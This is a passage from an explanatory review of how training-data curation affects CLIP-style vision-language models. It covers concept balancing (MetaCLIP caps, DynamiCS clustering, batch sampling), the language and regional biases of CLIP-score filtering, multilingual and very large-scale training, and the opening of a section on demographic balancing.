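Researchers can train models from scratch on data that differs only in how often each concept appears, keeping the network and the amount of training the same, to separate the effect of the data from that of the design. These experiments show that balancing concepts makes models considerably better at recognising rare things and somewhat better on average, but worse at recognising some common things. They also show that imbalance harms contrastive models less than ordinary image classifiers.

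### Why imbalance does less damage than expected

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares contrastive training with supervised classification, in which a model learns to choose from a fixed list of labels. It reports roughly 400 training experiments with the same type of image network, mostly on two datasets that cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ImageNet-Captions has about 450,000 ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. LAIONet has 3.26 million image-text pairs from LAION-400M and is far more imbalanced.

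For each model, they measured how closely a class's frequency in the training data correlated with the model's accuracy on that class and with how often the model predicted it, rightly or wrongly. The second correlation is high when a model guesses common classes when unsure. Both correlations were lower for contrastive models than for supervised ones, and the large released CLIP models showed almost no tendency to favour common classes in their predictions.

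Part of the reason is that a contrastive model chooses only among the texts in its current batch. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of T-shirts for every picture of a kuvasz, a large white guard dog. A supervised classifier gives each class $c$ a score $z_c$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_c$. If the right class is $y$, the derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c}=p_c-\mathbf{1}[c=y].$$

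Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its derivative, so it raises the score of the right class and slightly lowers every other score. Each T-shirt picture lowers the "kuvasz" score, so training lowers that score slightly 1,000 times for each time it raises it. The classifier learns to give "kuvasz" a low score, even for a picture of a white dog.

In contrastive training, the text "kuvasz" is a possible answer only when its own picture is in the batch. Most T-shirt pictures are in other batches, so they don't directly lower the word's score. When other pictures in the batch do lower it, the kuvasz picture is there to raise it. Training on other captions still affects the word indirectly because all texts share one encoder, but T-shirt pictures lower its score far less than they would in a classifier.

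Wen and colleagues tested this explanation by giving supervised classifiers the same protection. They made the classifier choose among a limited list of classes at each training step. The list contained the classes in the batch and, if needed, others drawn according to their frequency. A batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions contains only about 600 different classes. With the limited list, the classifier favoured common classes about as little as a contrastive model trained on bare captions such as "a photo of a kuvasz". Lists of about 100 classes worked best overall. Since the data and network stayed the same, this is good evidence that the limited list matters. Larger batches fit the explanation less well, because they contain more classes and should weaken the protection, but Wen and colleagues saw no noticeable effect.

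The same idea helped DINO, a method that learns from images alone by assigning them to thousands of groups. Its average score on 12 tests was 60.8% after training on ImageNet and 56.7% after training on the imbalanced LAIONet. Using a random quarter of the groups at each step raised the LAIONet score to 60.0%.

Contrastive models became more accurate and less tied to class frequency when their captions included descriptions and tags as well as titles. Wen and colleagues also saw both improvements as they increased the training data from a thirty-second of LAIONet to all of it. Contrastive training reduces the harm from imbalance but doesn't remove it. With the number of pairs fixed at 450,000, models trained with the web's class frequencies were more biased than a model trained on web images with the milder imbalance of ImageNet-Captions.

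### A weak correlation and a regular trend

These results may seem to conflict with the log-linear relation between concept frequency and accuracy, but that relation describes averages over many concepts. Suppose accuracy rises by six points for each tenfold increase in frequency, and the classes' frequencies have a standard deviation of one factor of ten. If accuracy also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of frequency is only

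$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{6^2+25^2}}\approx 0.23.$$

Wen and colleagues averaged accuracy across classes of similar frequency and found that rare classes still did worse, though accuracy varied widely within each group. In YFCC-15M, a Flickr dataset of 15 million pairs, 29 ImageNet classes matched fewer than ten captions each. A model trained on that dataset reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of them. Potter's wheels and curly-coated retrievers each had one matching caption, but the model recognised 72% of the potter's wheels and only 6% of the retrievers. It also recognised 48% of kuvasz pictures, a class with no matching captions, although the search may have missed some examples.

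The link between frequency and accuracy also depends on the classes tested. For large models, Wen and colleagues found a closer link on bird species, flowers and satellite images than on ImageNet, which consists mainly of familiar objects and animals. When they cut the rare classes in ImageNet-Captions to one picture or none, contrastive models trained from scratch failed on those classes. Models that started with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP did much better, because that encoder had already learned from 400 million image-text pairs how the names relate to one another. Limiting the answers in each batch stops common classes from crowding out rare ones, but it can't supply missing examples, so there is still a reason to change the data.

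### Capping common concepts

MetaCLIP caps the number of pairs for each entry in its list of words and phrases. If entry $e$ has $n_e$ matching captions and the cap is $t$, the entry selects each of its pairs with probability

$$p_e=\min\!\left(1,\frac{t}{n_e}\right).$$

With a cap of 20,000, an entry with 2 million matches selects about 1% of them. One selection is enough, so a pair stays in the dataset with probability

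$$1-\prod_{e}(1-p_e).$$

A caption that matches three entries, each matched by 2 million captions, has about a 3% chance of being kept, so captions that match more entries are more likely to be kept. Some of the benefit of balancing may come from these more detailed captions, which also helped in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

Xu and colleagues trained a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) on several versions of their Common Crawl data. Each training run used 12.8 billion image-text pairs, counting repeats.

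| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random web pairs in all languages | 1.1 billion | 54.1% |
| Random English pairs | 400 million | 57.4% |
| Pairs that match the list, unbalanced | 400 million | 60.8% |
| All pairs that match the list | 1.6 billion | 61.9% |
| Pairs that match the list, balanced | 400 million | 65.5% |

Balancing added 4.7 points at the same dataset size. Repeated runs typically differed by only about 0.1 points, so chance can't explain the gain. The balanced model also beat the one trained on the full pool from which its data was drawn. The fixed length of training helps explain this. Each model was trained on 12.8 billion pairs, counting repeats, so it saw each pair eight times with the full pool of 1.6 billion and 32 times with the balanced set of 400 million. Removing common pairs therefore meant that the model saw each rare pair four times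 as often. Removing them might help less if training were much longer.

The exact cap hardly affected ImageNet accuracy, which was 65.5% with a cap of 15,000 or 20,000 and 65.4% with 35,000. Applying the cap during training, so that the model saw different pictures of common things over time, raised accuracy slightly to 66.1%.

*The Benefits of Balance* (2024) mathematically connects MetaCLIP's balancing rule to the contrastive loss. It treats each as a single step of a procedure that reweights data to bring the frequencies of images or texts closer to a target. The loss does this within a batch, while MetaCLIP does it for the keywords in a whole dataset.

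### Resampling clusters of similar images

A cap removes common pairs but doesn't show rare ones more often than the others that remain. DynamiCS, the method that Liang and colleagues developed, does both. It uses the image model DINOv2 to sort the training pictures into 50,000 clusters, then merges clusters that lie close together. From a cluster with $c_i$ pictures, it draws

$$S_i=T\,\frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}$$

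samples in each pass, where $T$ is the total number of samples. Pictures in small clusters may appear several times in one pass. If $\alpha$ is 1, each cluster keeps its original share. If $\alpha$ is 0, every cluster contributes equally. With $\alpha=0.2$, a cluster 1,000 times larger than another supplies only about four times as many samples, because $1000^{0.2}\approx 3.98$.

Liang and colleagues compared values of $\alpha$ in short training runs on a filtered part of the DataComp pool. Let It Wag! is the test of 290 rare concepts.

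| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal clusters) | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 | 39.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.4 | 38.2% | 19.6% |
| 0.6 | 36.9% | 17.5% |
| 0.8 | 36.4% | 15.6% |
| 1 (original shares) | 33.8% | 13.4% |
| 2 (large clusters favoured) | 19.4% | 5.1% |

A setting of 0.2 scored highest on both tests, above full equality (0), which Liang and colleagues take as support for keeping some of the original imbalance. But the 0.7-point difference between the two settings is small and could easily change with another dataset or a longer run. The advantage of either setting over the original shares is much clearer.

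A longer experiment separated the effect of balancing from that of drawing a new sample in every pass, which DynamiCS also does. All four models saw the same number of pictures, and each pass used a sample half the size of the dataset.

| Sampling | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same sample in every pass | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| Random, new sample in every pass | 66.2% | 36.2% |
| Balanced, same sample in every pass | 68.0% | 43.7% |
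| Balanced, new sample in every pass | 69.2% | 46.5% |

Accuracy rose by 11 points on rare concepts and by 4.7 points on ImageNet. Balancing accounts for most of the gain on rare concepts, since drawing new random samples without balancing added only 0.7 points. On LAION-400M, the full method raised accuracy on rare concepts from 31.9% to 42.1% and on ImageNet from 59.8% to 65.0%. Preparing the clusters for the DataComp experiment took about 24 additional hours on one graphics processor, compared with 95 for training, and later runs can reuse the clusters.

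Liang and colleagues contrast their method with density-based pruning, which also groups images into clusters. Density-based pruning first removes duplicates, then discards images from each cluster according to the cluster's complexity. They report that this works consistently better than discarding images at random. But it ignores whether a cluster is rare, so a small cluster may lose a larger share of its images than a big one. For example, if the few images of a rare snake all look alike, the method might treat many of them as redundant.

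### Birds gain and cars lose

MetaCLIP balances words in captions and DynamiCS balances groups of images, but they have very similar effects on particular tests. In this table, "unbalanced" means the full matched pool for MetaCLIP and the fixed random sample for DynamiCS. Their experiments used different networks and data, so the useful comparison is within each pair of columns.

| Test | MetaCLIP, unbalanced | MetaCLIP, balanced | DynamiCS, unbalanced | DynamiCS, balanced |
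|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 50.8% | 63.4% | 50.7% | 65.2% |
| Flower species | 64.5% | 68.5% | 70.6% | 75.9% |
| Aircraft models | 19.9% | 26.8% | 10.1% | 14.2% |
| Car models | 77.0% | 70.7% | 83.7% | 74.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 58.2% | 41.5% | 53.3% | 41.2% |

Scores on car models fell by six to nine points, probably because the web has huge numbers of car advertisements, many of which state the make, model and year, and balancing removes a large share of them. The results for digits are harder to interpret because they vary a lot between training runs with similar data. Balancing raised scores on 19 of Xu and colleagues' 26 tests and lowered them on seven. The average rose by only 1.6 points, much less than ImageNet accuracy alone suggests.

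A comparison of two larger MetaCLIP datasets shows the same trade-off. From a pool of 10.7 billion matched pairs, Xu and colleagues selected 1 billion with a cap of 20,000 and 2.5 billion with a cap of 170,000, then trained models on each for the same length of time. The smallest network scored 71.4% on birds and 73.0% on cars with the tighter cap, and 67.8% and 77.2% with the looser one. The averages over all tests were within half a point of each other, so a developer choosing between the caps should compare results on the categories that matter for their use.

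### Balancing each batch

Another approach keeps the whole dataset and balances each batch as training goes along. Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*. They used software to tag 128 million web images with 12,253 concepts and to locate each concept in the picture, which removes some false tags. At each training step, their method draws 20,480 pairs at random and keeps 4,096. It builds the smaller batch one picture at a time, choosing the picture with the highest score

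$$h(i)=\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{c\in C_i}\left(\frac{t_c-n_c}{t_c}+\frac{1}{F_c}\right).$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of concepts in picture $i$, $t_c$ is the target number of pictures with concept $c$, $n_c$ is the number with that concept already chosen, and $F_c$ is the number with it among the 20,480. A concept that has reached its target adds nothing to the score. Suppose the target is 40 for both zebras and trees. If five of the pictures show zebras and the batch has none yet, "zebra" scores 1.2. If 2,000 show trees and the batch already has 30, "tree" scores about 0.25. A picture of a zebra beside a tree gets the average, about 0.73, so the method would first choose a picture that shows only a zebra.

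The table shows results for a small CLIP model. Ghosh and colleagues made the capped version by applying MetaCLIP's rule to their image tags instead of to captions.

| Selection | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Average over classification tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 17.3% | 5.1% | 28.2% |
| Capped dataset | 18.2% | 5.3% | 26.9% |
| Balanced batches | 21.9% | 7.5% | 30.7% |

These scores are low because the models saw only 128 million pairs, 1% of the usual amount for CLIP. The comparison with capping also doesn't separate the effect of balance from that of variety, because the capped model saw the same 25.6 million pairs five times, while the method with balanced batches could keep choosing new pictures of common things from the full collection. Xu and colleagues found that capping during training added much less than capping itself did, but their models trained for 100 times as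 long.

Balanced batches still helped in a run ten times as long, although their advantage shrank slightly once some pictures had appeared up to 50 times. When Ghosh and colleagues first removed the pairs with low CLIP scores, balancing still raised accuracy on rare concepts from 10.7% to 12.7% for CLIP and from 11.9% to 12.6% for a SigLIP model.

The best mix of training images depends on the task. For image search, Ghosh and colleagues chose the images with the most concepts instead of balancing concepts, because search tests tend to use crowded scenes with detailed captions. On one such test, the share of searches whose top result was correct rose from 16.2% to 21.9%. The same image collection can serve several uses if nobody has discarded part of it beforehand.

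### Balancing in current models

Developers of generative models have started to balance their data in similar ways. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes an openly released family of models trained on 85 million balanced images from eight sources. Some of the sources have no captions, so MetaCLIP's text matching would not work on them. The developers instead used a trained MetaCLIP model to find which of the 500,000 concepts on MetaCLIP's list were closest to each image. They then sampled images in inverse proportion to the frequency of their concepts, which roughly corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0 in DynamiCS. Another model wrote new captions in English and Chinese.

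The larger of the two models outperformed Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 18 of 27 tests. It also differs from Qwen2.5-VL-7B in its image encoder, language model and other training data, so this result doesn't show how much the balancing helped.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026) use a coarser method in *JoyAI-Image*, which describes a model from the Chinese retailer JD that interprets, generates and edits images. For the part that interprets images, they set a separate sampling rate for each source dataset so that the biggest sources wouldn't dominate the 11.3 million training examples. This balances the kinds of task, such as reading charts and judging distances, but doesn't control how often a particular animal or object appears.

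*DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) balances data by both caption and image cluster. It criticises MetaCLIP for ignoring how often things appear in the images themselves. Captions in its data pool don't always identify what is pictured. "Click to enlarge" could accompany any picture, and "Certified pre-owned 2018" presumably describes a car but doesn't mention one.

### Lists, clusters and repeated pictures

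Every method needs a way to decide what counts as one concept. MetaCLIP applies one cap to each entry on its list, so captions about the bird and the machine share the cap for "crane". If "cash machine" and "ATM" are both on the list, each has its own cap, and the dataset can include up to twice as many pairs for the same object. Balancing doesn't protect a rare concept that isn't on the list, and MetaCLIP drops any pair whose caption matches no entry.

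Clustering avoids the need for a list, but the clusters depend on the model that forms them. If DINOv2 places two similar snakes in the same cluster, the sampling can't favour the rarer one. It may also split pictures of a common thing across many clusters, which gives that thing a larger share of the sample. Merging nearby clusters reduces this problem. In Liang and colleagues' short runs, merging 50,000 clusters into about 10,800 raised ImageNet accuracy from 34.9% to 39.2%. The initial number of clusters had a much smaller effect.

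The quality of the original pool also limits the result. Xu and colleagues applied their rule to DataComp's unfiltered pool and selected 1 billion pairs. A small model trained on these pairs scored 65.4% on ImageNet, no better than one trained on 400 million pairs from their own pool. They suspect that DataComp's collection method missed images whose web addresses are written in a shortened form, which good websites often use.

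Repeating rare pictures also adds no new views of their subject. In the main DataComp experiment, DynamiCS drew about 65 million samples per pass from around 10,800 clusters. Its formula implies that a cluster of 1,000 pictures supplied at least 3,600 of those samples, so each picture appeared at least 36 times on average over about ten passes. Under random sampling, it would have appeared about five times. If half the pictures in a cluster came from one photographer's visit to a zoo, much of the extra training would be on pictures of that zoo.

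Synthetic images are one possible source of variety. In *PolyGen*, Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write captions about concepts from MetaCLIP's list, balanced the captions with MetaCLIP's rule and used four different image generators to illustrate each one. Their model scored 19% higher on a combined measure than one trained on the same number of images from a single generator. Some of the gain may come from also training the model to reject captions with one altered detail. Models trained only on synthetic images still do worse than those trained on real ones, and a generator trained on few pictures of kuvasz dogs may not draw them well.

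Balancing objects doesn't balance the people shown with them. If 2 million pictures have the caption "nurse" and 90% show women, a random sample of 20,000 will contain about 18,000 pictures of women. The dataset will have fewer nurses, but the association between nurses and women will be just as strong. Sampling by cluster could change the proportion if men and women in uniform fell into different clusters. However, the tests of DynamiCS cover object recognition and image search, not gender or race. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) finds that even balancing groups of people directly is "impactful but insufficient" for fair behaviour.

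## Training experiments that change filtering and language

Filtering usually removes most of a web dataset before anyone balances it. CLIP-score filtering, which keeps the image-text pairs that an older model scores as a good match, tends to improve new models' ImageNet performance. It also removes pairs with non-English text more often than pairs with English text, and the people and places in those images are lost with them. Several groups have measured the effects of this loss by training models on differently filtered data or by translating the text first.

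### Two pairs in one filter

Suppose a shop's website has a photograph of trainers with the alt text "Men's running shoes, blue". A Kenyan food blog has a photograph of maize porridge and greens with the Swahili text "ugali na sukuma wiki", which names the two foods. Both texts describe their images correctly. The standard filter for DataComp's pool keeps the pairs with the top 30% of CLIP scores. For the larger of two CLIP versions, that means a score of at least 0.243, according to *Who's in and who's out?*

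The shoe pair might score 0.31, so the filter would keep it. The second pair might score 0.17 because CLIP was trained on English text and its embedding of the Swahili caption carries little of the meaning. The filter drops a pair with a score that low, which can mean either that the caption is wrong or that the model represents the language poorly.

DataComp-1B's second condition, that an image resemble something in ImageNet, also favours the shoes, because "running shoe" is an ImageNet class. Ugali has no class of its own, but the photograph might still pass because it looks like mashed potato, which is a class.

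Gadre and colleagues compared filters by training a model on each filtered dataset and testing it on 38 tasks, of which ImageNet is the most prominent. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues point out in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) that 53% of ImageNet's pictures come from America and Great Britain. A model's ImageNet score doesn't drop if it has never seen ugali, so anyone tuning a filter on ImageNet has no reason to keep a Kenyan photo of ugali and its caption. The 38 tasks include GeoDE and Dollar Street, which use photos from many countries, but these two have little weight in the average score.

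### What the filter drops

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues) ran this filter on 12.8 million pairs from the pool. English made up 35.5% of the captions in a sample, and 48% of the English pairs passed, compared with 30% of all pairs. These figures imply that about 20% of the non-English pairs passed and that English made up about 57% of the filtered data. Among the other languages, Spanish, Dutch and French had some of the highest pass rates, and languages that were rarer in the pool tended to have lower rates.

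Pairs from websites in non-Western countries also passed filtering less often. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, the difference between regions shrank but did not always disappear, so language explains part of the gap. Something else about the pictures or captions explains the rest.

The effects on groups of people were smaller and less uniform. In about 11,000 images with a single face, those that Amazon's face software labelled as male passed the filter 3.8 percentage points more often than those it labelled as female. Filtering raised the male share of these images from 59% to 62% (from 42% more men than women to 64% more). Pictures of young girls passed more often than pictures of young boys, but above the age of 20, pictures of men passed more often than pictures of women.

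Images labelled as Asian passed the filter least often, followed by those labelled White, Latino and Black. This order doesn't fit the simple explanation that the filter removes minorities. The labels are rough because they came from CLIP's own embeddings. In a check on photographs with known labels, the method correctly labelled only 65% of Latino women.

Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions that named other groups. Among captions with "woman" or "women", 61% passed. This may be because captions about sexuality more often refer to something a photograph can't show, such as a court ruling. If so, the low scores may fairly measure how well the image and caption match, but the dataset still ends up with fewer of these pairs. Hong and colleagues note that their rates don't show what would happen if only the group changed,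 because some groups may appear more often on sites with careful alt text. Stock photography sites, which sell pictures with literal descriptions, had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website.

### One model, three versions of the web

Hong and colleagues did not train models on the filtered data. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of language by training the same SigLIP model on three versions of Google's WebLI dataset. The first had only English image-text pairs, the second had pairs in all languages, and the third had the same pairs as the second with the text machine-translated into English. The researchers trained three models on each version to measure chance variation, and each model saw 10 billion pairs. The landmark test has 1,542 photographs of 884 places in 84 countries.

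| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| MSCOCO, finding the caption | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

The English-only model misidentified the Milad Tower in Iran as Canada's CN Tower, and the cathedral of São Paulo as a basilica in Montreal. Training on global data helped most with landmarks, presumably because pages in the local language are most likely to name them.

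Untranslated global data made almost no difference for household objects. The tests use English class names, which put the global model at a disadvantage because much of its training was in other languages. With the data translated into English, the gains on Dollar Street and GeoDE were statistically significant but small, at 1.4 and 1.0 points. They were larger for poorer homes, and the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest groups on Dollar Street fell from 32.5 points with English-only data to 27.4 with translated data.

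Pouget and colleagues also tested the image encoder without any text. They trained a simple classifier on its embeddings to guess which country a photograph came from, using at most 25 examples per country. On GeoDE, the classifier was right 23.2% of the time with the English-only encoder and 37.1% with the global one. English prompts can't explain this difference, so the encoders must have learned different things from the pictures. But the test only measures how well an encoder's embeddings distinguish places, and an encoder could separate Kenya from Norway by the walls and light in the photographs while still failing to recognise a stove in either country.

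### English at the end, or mixed in throughout

Pouget and colleagues recommend training on global data first and then briefly on English data, which they say improves cultural understanding without lowering scores on the popular tests. Their figures support this, but the improvement that remains after the English training is small. In the table, "global" means the translated version, which includes some pairs originally in English.

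| Training | ImageNet | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| English throughout | 70.4% | 43.8% |
| Global throughout | 68.2% | 49.5% |
| Global, then English for the last sixth | 70.3% | 45.9% |
| Mixed, five parts English to one part global | 70.3% | 46.4% |
| Mixed, equal parts | 69.7% | 48.3% |
| English, then global for the last third | 68.4% | 49.2% |

Finishing training on English data recovered all of the ImageNet accuracy but kept only about 2 of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks. Mixing the two datasets in equal parts kept 4.5 of those points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points, which looks like the better compromise for most purposes. However, mixing requires training a new model, while further training of an existing one can take less than a twelfth of the compute.

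They also write that models trained on English first stay behind on the diverse tests even after further training on global data. For landmarks, this is true only when the global period is short. A model trained on global data for the last third of training did about as well as one trained only on global data. Data used late in training seems to matter more here than data used early. One point on this test is only about 15 photographs, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

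### Translating before filtering

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a filter that handles non-English captions poorly would keep different image-caption pairs if those captions were translated into English. They translated the captions in a DataComp pool of 128 million pairs, using software that covers 200 languages, and scored the pairs before and after with a public version of the Data Filtering Network. Pairs with originally English captions made up about a third of the pool. Their share of the top-scoring fifth fell from 58% before translation to 43% after. The two top fifths shared only two-thirds of their images.

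A good translation of the Kenyan caption, such as "maize porridge and collard greens", could lift that pair over the threshold, but a word-for-word one might not, since "sukuma wiki" literally means "push the week". The software did make mistakes of this kind. It identified a Romanian advertisement for a double bed as Catalan and described the bed as a "bedroom floor" that was "married".

The researchers trained a small CLIP model on each selection, choosing the filter's strictness that gave the best average.

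| Training data after filtering | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 28.3% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| Original captions | 31.6% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
| The same pairs, captions translated | 30.4% | 66.8% | 33.1% |
| Captions translated, then filtered | 32.9% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
| Second and fourth selections together | 33.6% | 72.5% | 36.1% |

Translating the captions of pairs that had already passed the filter made the model worse, so the improvement came from the pairs that the new scores added. With ten times as much training, the model trained on the combined data reached 45.6% on ImageNet, compared with 41.4% for the original captions. This comparison slightly overstates the gain, because a stricter filter on the original captions would have given 42.3%.

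It is less clear whether the new pictures or the new text helped. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the newly selected images but had a captioning model describe them, ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 28.3%, which suggests that varied pictures alone are not enough. They call this experiment exploratory because the captioning model was trained on few multilingual examples and may have described unfamiliar scenes badly.

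The regional results are also hard to explain by representation alone. GeoDE scores rose most for Africa, by 5.5 points, and second most for Europe, even though African languages made up only a small part of the training data. Training on more varied pictures of common objects may simply produce a better encoder.

English-only data gave the worst ImageNet score here but the best in the experiments by Pouget and colleagues, probably because Nguyen and colleagues had far fewer English pairs to draw on than the WebLI dataset that Pouget and colleagues used. Nguyen and colleagues started with about 40 million English pairs, their filter kept 16 million, and the model went through these eight times. Non-English pairs replace repeats and poor matches when good English pairs are scarce, but replace other good English pairs when those are plentiful.

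### What filtering saves

The main argument for a strict filter is that it gives more accuracy for the same amount of computing. Nguyen and colleagues varied how much of the pool they kept, using the original captions.

| Share of pairs kept | ImageNet, short training | ImageNet, ten times longer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31.6% | 42.3% |
| 30% | 29.7% | 41.4% |
| 40% | 26.7% | 41.7% |

Keeping twice as many pairs lowered performance by 4.9 points in the short runs but only 0.6 in the long runs. Much of the harm from noisy pairs comes from using up training that could have gone to better pairs, so a group with a small training budget has good reason to filter strictly. Even the loosest setting here discards 60% of the pool, and results for random web pairs in the MetaCLIP experiments suggest that the loss can be larger without curation.

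Loosening the filter did not help the worst region on GeoDE, where accuracy fell slightly in both the short and long runs. A looser threshold only admits the next pairs in the same ranking, which still places many good foreign-language pairs low. Changing how the pairs are scored, as translation does, helped more than changing the threshold.

Unfiltered web data also contains pornography, abuse and hateful text, but a CLIP score is a poor tool for removing them. Hong and colleagues looked up the source websites of about 400,000 pairs in DataComp's pool, from which Gadre and colleagues had already tried to remove unsafe material. Of these, 4,104 came from sites classed as pornographic, violent or extremist. The CLIP filter kept 25% of those pairs, only slightly less than the 30% it kept overall. Hong and colleagues estimate that it would keep about 33 million such pairs from the whole pool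 of 12.8 billion. The filter worked better on explicit captions, removing 200 of the 211 they found.

A curator therefore needs a separate safety filter whether or not CLIP scores are used. Pouget and colleagues applied one to the "unfiltered" data in the Google experiments, removing sensitive material and personal information. When they call for "no filter", they are objecting to selection by language, not defending the use of raw web data.

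### One hundred billion pairs

If strict filters remove rare cultures and languages, one alternative is to collect enough data that even rare things appear often. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) gathered 100 billion pairs without selecting for quality or language, again after removing harmful images and personal information. They trained separate SigLIP models on the full dataset, a random tenth of it and a random hundredth. Every model saw 100 billion examples in total, so those trained on the smaller datasets saw each pair 10 or 100 times. The following results are for the largest model.

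| Test | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| MSCOCO, finding the caption | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Landmarks | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Dollar Street, guessing the place | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Finding an image from a Telugu caption | 15.6% | 20.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the extra data barely improves results on Western-centred tests but significantly improves cultural diversity. Most of the cultural improvement is in guessing where a photograph was taken. Accuracy at naming household objects rose by about one percentage point, not much more than on ImageNet. For the poorest homes it rose from 33.9% to 34.1%, and the gap between the richest and poorest homes barely changed. When the researchers built the image encoders into PaliGemma, a generative model from Google, they saw no consistent gain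 from more data.

The evidence is stronger for languages. Telugu makes up 0.036% of the data, or about 3.6 million pairs in the smaller dataset and 36 million in the larger. Maori makes up only 0.001%, or about a million pairs out of 100 billion, and the model still matched only about 1% of Maori captions correctly. Wang and colleagues then raised seven scarce languages to 1% of the training data each. For Maori, this meant showing each pair about 1,000 times as often, with no new pictures or captions. Results for the seven languages improved on average, and those for more common languages fell slightly.

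They also tested quality filters at a larger scale than Nguyen and colleagues, training models on three sets of 5 billion pairs. They chose one set by CLIP score, one with a classifier trained on the raw web data, and one at random from English pairs. The CLIP-filtered set gave the best results on Western-centred tests, but both filtered sets did worse than the random one on cultural diversity. Since the CLIP-filtered and random sets were both in English, language can't fully explain the difference between them. A CLIP filter apparently also removes English pairs about less familiar places, which fits the regional gaps Hong and colleagues found within English text.

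### A cap for each language

MetaCLIP 2 avoids the problem of an English-language filter by not using a filtering model. Its project page, Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025), estimates that about 60% of the web is non-English and lists two obstacles to training on that data. Methods for selecting and balancing English captions don't carry over directly to other languages, and earlier multilingual CLIP models tended to do worse than English-only ones.

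Chuang and colleagues instead give each language its own list of concepts and its own cap on the number of image-text pairs kept per concept. The Kenyan photograph passes the matching step if "ugali" is on the Swahili list. Suppose the Swahili word for "photo" has 100,000 matches and "ugali" has 200. With the cap of 170,000 that MetaCLIP used for one of its English datasets, all of these pairs stay and "photo" remains 500 times as common as "ugali". With a cap of 1,000, it is five times as common.

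Training on more languages does not seem to have hurt English performance. In the ImageNet averages from Sarridis and colleagues, the MetaCLIP 2 models did slightly better than those trained on MetaCLIP's English pairs, although the two groups contain models of different sizes.

Performance on rare languages can still be improved. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) continues training MetaCLIP 2 with an added loss term that brings captions in 11 languages closer together. The researchers chose the settings that helped the five rarest languages most without harming the others. Scores also rose slightly in English, from 50.9% to 53.1%, and in French, from 71.5% to 72.2%. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that multilingual training did not lower English accuracy in generative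 models.

### How much of the trade-off comes from the tests

With a fixed amount of training, every Telugu pair replaces another pair, so some trade-off is unavoidable. English makes up about 35% of the data that Wang and colleagues collected. If WebLI has a similar share, Pouget and colleagues' global model was trained on about 3.5 billion English pairs, while their English-only model was trained on 10 billion. The global model's loss of 3.6 points on ImageNet is fairly small given that difference.

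Some of the loss seems to come from noise in the added data. Pouget and colleagues repeated the comparison after a quality filter trained on global data had removed about 60% of the pairs. The English-only model's lead over the translated model on ImageNet shrank from 2.1 points to 0.6. The translated model still led by 2.2 points on Dollar Street and 2.5 on landmarks. On MSCOCO the English-only model kept a 3.9-point lead, so filtering did not remove the loss on every benchmark. These were single runs on a smaller dataset.

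Results also depend on the choice of test. Crossmodal-3600 has 3,600 photographs from regions that speak 36 different languages, with captions by native speakers, but its scores don't simply measure global coverage or language ability. When the captions were in English or translated into English, Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference between their three models. Many of the photographs look like tourists' pictures, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world show cars. The largest model that Wang and colleagues trained found the right caption for 72% of the images in French and 50% in English, although English was the most common language in its data. Pouget and colleagues noticed that captions in other languages tended to be more detailed, which makes them easier to match.

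ImageNet and Dollar Street show most clearly that the ranking depends on the test. Pouget and colleagues matched 96 Dollar Street topics to ImageNet classes, so the two tests use similar labels but photographs from different places. The English-only model was more accurate than the globally trained one on ImageNet but less accurate on Dollar Street overall. It was still more accurate on the Dollar Street photographs from North America and Europe, so a developer whose users all live in those regions would lose some accuracy by switching to global data.

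## Training experiments that balance demographic groups

Balancing how often nurses appear in a dataset doesn't change the share of women among them. To change that share, a curator has to label the people in the pictures and then select, repeat or alter pictures according to the labels. The largest test of this approach is *CLIP the Bias*, for which Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 150 contrastive models. Balancing readily reduced the models' general bias toward the word "man". It also weakened the links between particular occupations and one gender, but these were harder to reduce.

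### How M4 selects pairs

The method, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), gives each image-text pair a weight $q$. Let $s_k$ be 1 if the pair shows group $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, let $y_r$ be 1 if word $r$ applies to the pair, and let $\pi_k$ be the share of the data that the group should have. The weights must satisfy

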